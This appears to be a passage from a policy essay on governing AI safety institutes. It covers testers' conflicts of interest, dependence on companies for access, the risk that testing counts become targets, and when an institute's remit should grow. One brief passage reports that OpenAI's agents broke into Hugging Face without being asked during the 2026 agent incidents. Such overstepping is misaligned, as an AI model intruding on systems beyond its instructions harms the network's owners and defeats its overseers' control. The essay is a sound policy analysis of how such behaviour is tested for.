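Even a good mandate can't remove every incentive to go easy on a company, such as a tester's hope of working there. Outsiders would struggle to notice lenient testing, because it can end with no findings, as can a thorough test of a safe model.

Long bans on moving between institutes and companies would make hiring harder when so few people have the skills. A narrower rule would restrict hiring less. Testers would leave a company's tests on the day they began discussing a job there, and would not test a former employer's models for 12 months, the minimum period that the EU examines when it appoints outside experts. Repeating a few tests abroad would also help, because testers would know that someone else might find what the first test missed.

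Dependence on companies for access is harder to fix. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) points out that institutes need good relations with AI companies to test their models, which makes fears of industry influence particularly difficult to settle. An institute that finds an embarrassing weakness in one model may soften its report, even if the company doesn't ask, because it hopes to receive the company's next model. Araujo and colleagues had already listed closeness to industry among the criticisms of the first institutes, although they also thought it had been productive.

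The institute can reduce this pressure by agreeing the terms of publication before each test, when neither side knows the result. It could also keep a public log of each model it asked to test, the developer's answer and stated reasons, and how long access lasted. A refusal would then do some damage to the company's reputation. Without the length of access, a company could offer a single afternoon and appear cooperative. With such a log, Parliament would have learned of the refusal to give access to Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 from AISI instead of a newspaper, though the log would not have secured that access.

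In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer should restrict outside work most where performance in the main job is hardest to measure. A salesperson on commission can be allowed to run a few errands during the day because lost sales reduce their own pay, but an official on a fixed salary has no such check. Careful evaluation is very hard to measure, so the head of an institute should face unusually strict limits on holding a second job.

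By that standard, Japan should ask J-AISI's director to give up her post at an insurance company, even though nobody has shown that it affected her work. Jade Leung's two roles in Britain were both in government, so she had no private employer to please. Her difficulty was that success as an adviser was more visible than success as chief technology officer, because a Prime Minister notices good advice the same day, while a flaw in a test may stay hidden for a year.

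Governments also tend to count tests. AISI reports more than 30 models tested and the American center more than 40 evaluations. These figures are reasonable measures of activity but would make poor targets. If a ministry doubled the target without adding staff, testers would have half as much time for each model. If a model's safeguards take six hours to break and the testers stop after three, they would report that they found no way through, and the test would still count toward the target.

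Better signs of success include how often other laboratories reproduce the institute's findings, how many serious flaws developers fix before release, and how accurate the institute's past forecasts were. Staff could manipulate these measures too, for example by choosing findings that are easy to reproduce, so legislators should use them to ask questions rather than to set bonuses or next year's budget.

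### When a remit should grow

A strict list of subjects can quickly become outdated. The governments at the Bletchley Park summit signed a declaration in November 2023 (quoted by Araujo and colleagues). In it they expressed special concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and mentioned unintended problems of control in more general terms.

A law that copied only the three named subjects would have missed an important part of the agent incidents of 2026. The institute could have tested whether a model could break into a company's network when told to, but it might have had no authority to test whether agents would do so without being asked, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. The general phrase about control would have covered both. This is the best argument for defining a remit by the harm to prevent and leaving the techniques and types of system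 open.

The institute should still take on a new subject only if there is evidence of a severe risk that its present remit does not cover. It should be able to measure that risk, or have a credible plan to learn how. The work should need the institute's particular advantages, such as access to unreleased models, and should not give it a stake in the result. The work should also come with enough money, estimated in the worked budget at about $13 million a year for each new area of risk.

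Testing whether agents act outside their instructions easily meets these conditions. Investigating a break-in is a borderline case. Britain gave that work to a separate unit, and AISI can still build tests from what the investigators learn.

AISI's work on criminal misuse is justified where it measures how much a model helps someone create abuse images or commit fraud, and less justified where it helps police with individual cases. Japan's request that J-AISI assess copyright infringement is not justified, because the risk is not severe in the same sense and lawyers would do most of the work. The American body's task of resisting foreign regulation is more clearly unjustified, because it gives the body nothing to measure.

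Wilson's cases are a reason not to set the conditions too high. An institute full of researchers who enjoy designing experiments may resist urgent but tedious work, and could use the conditions as an excuse to avoid it. davekasten concludes that governments should sometimes create a new agency that wants the job instead of forcing it on one that does not. Ting mentions an older argument for some overlap, which is that two agencies with similar tasks protect the government against the failure of one. Both arguments are weaker for AI testing than for most public services, because two institutes would compete for the same specialists. They make the most sense where the new work needs different people, as with investigating incidents.

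The same review should apply when a minister removes a subject. A test may stop being useful because every new model passes it, or another agency may do the work better. Either is a good reason to stop, but the minister should have to name who will do the work instead. This requirement would have exposed the gap that British ministers left when they removed bias from AISI's focus.
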